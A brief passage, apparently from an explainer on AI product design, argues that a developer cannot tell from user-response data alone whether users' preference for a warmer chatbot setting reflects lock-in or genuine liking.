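| Leave their wishes as they would have been without it | 0 |

The same applies to lock-in. With a good comparison group, the developer can establish that users want a warmth of 2 because the chatbot gave it to them. That may be a reason to look more closely at how the change came about, but it doesn't establish that she should go back to 1, because people can also come to like something for good reasons after trying it. All four rows are based on the same user response, so she can't choose between them by collecting more data on how users respond.
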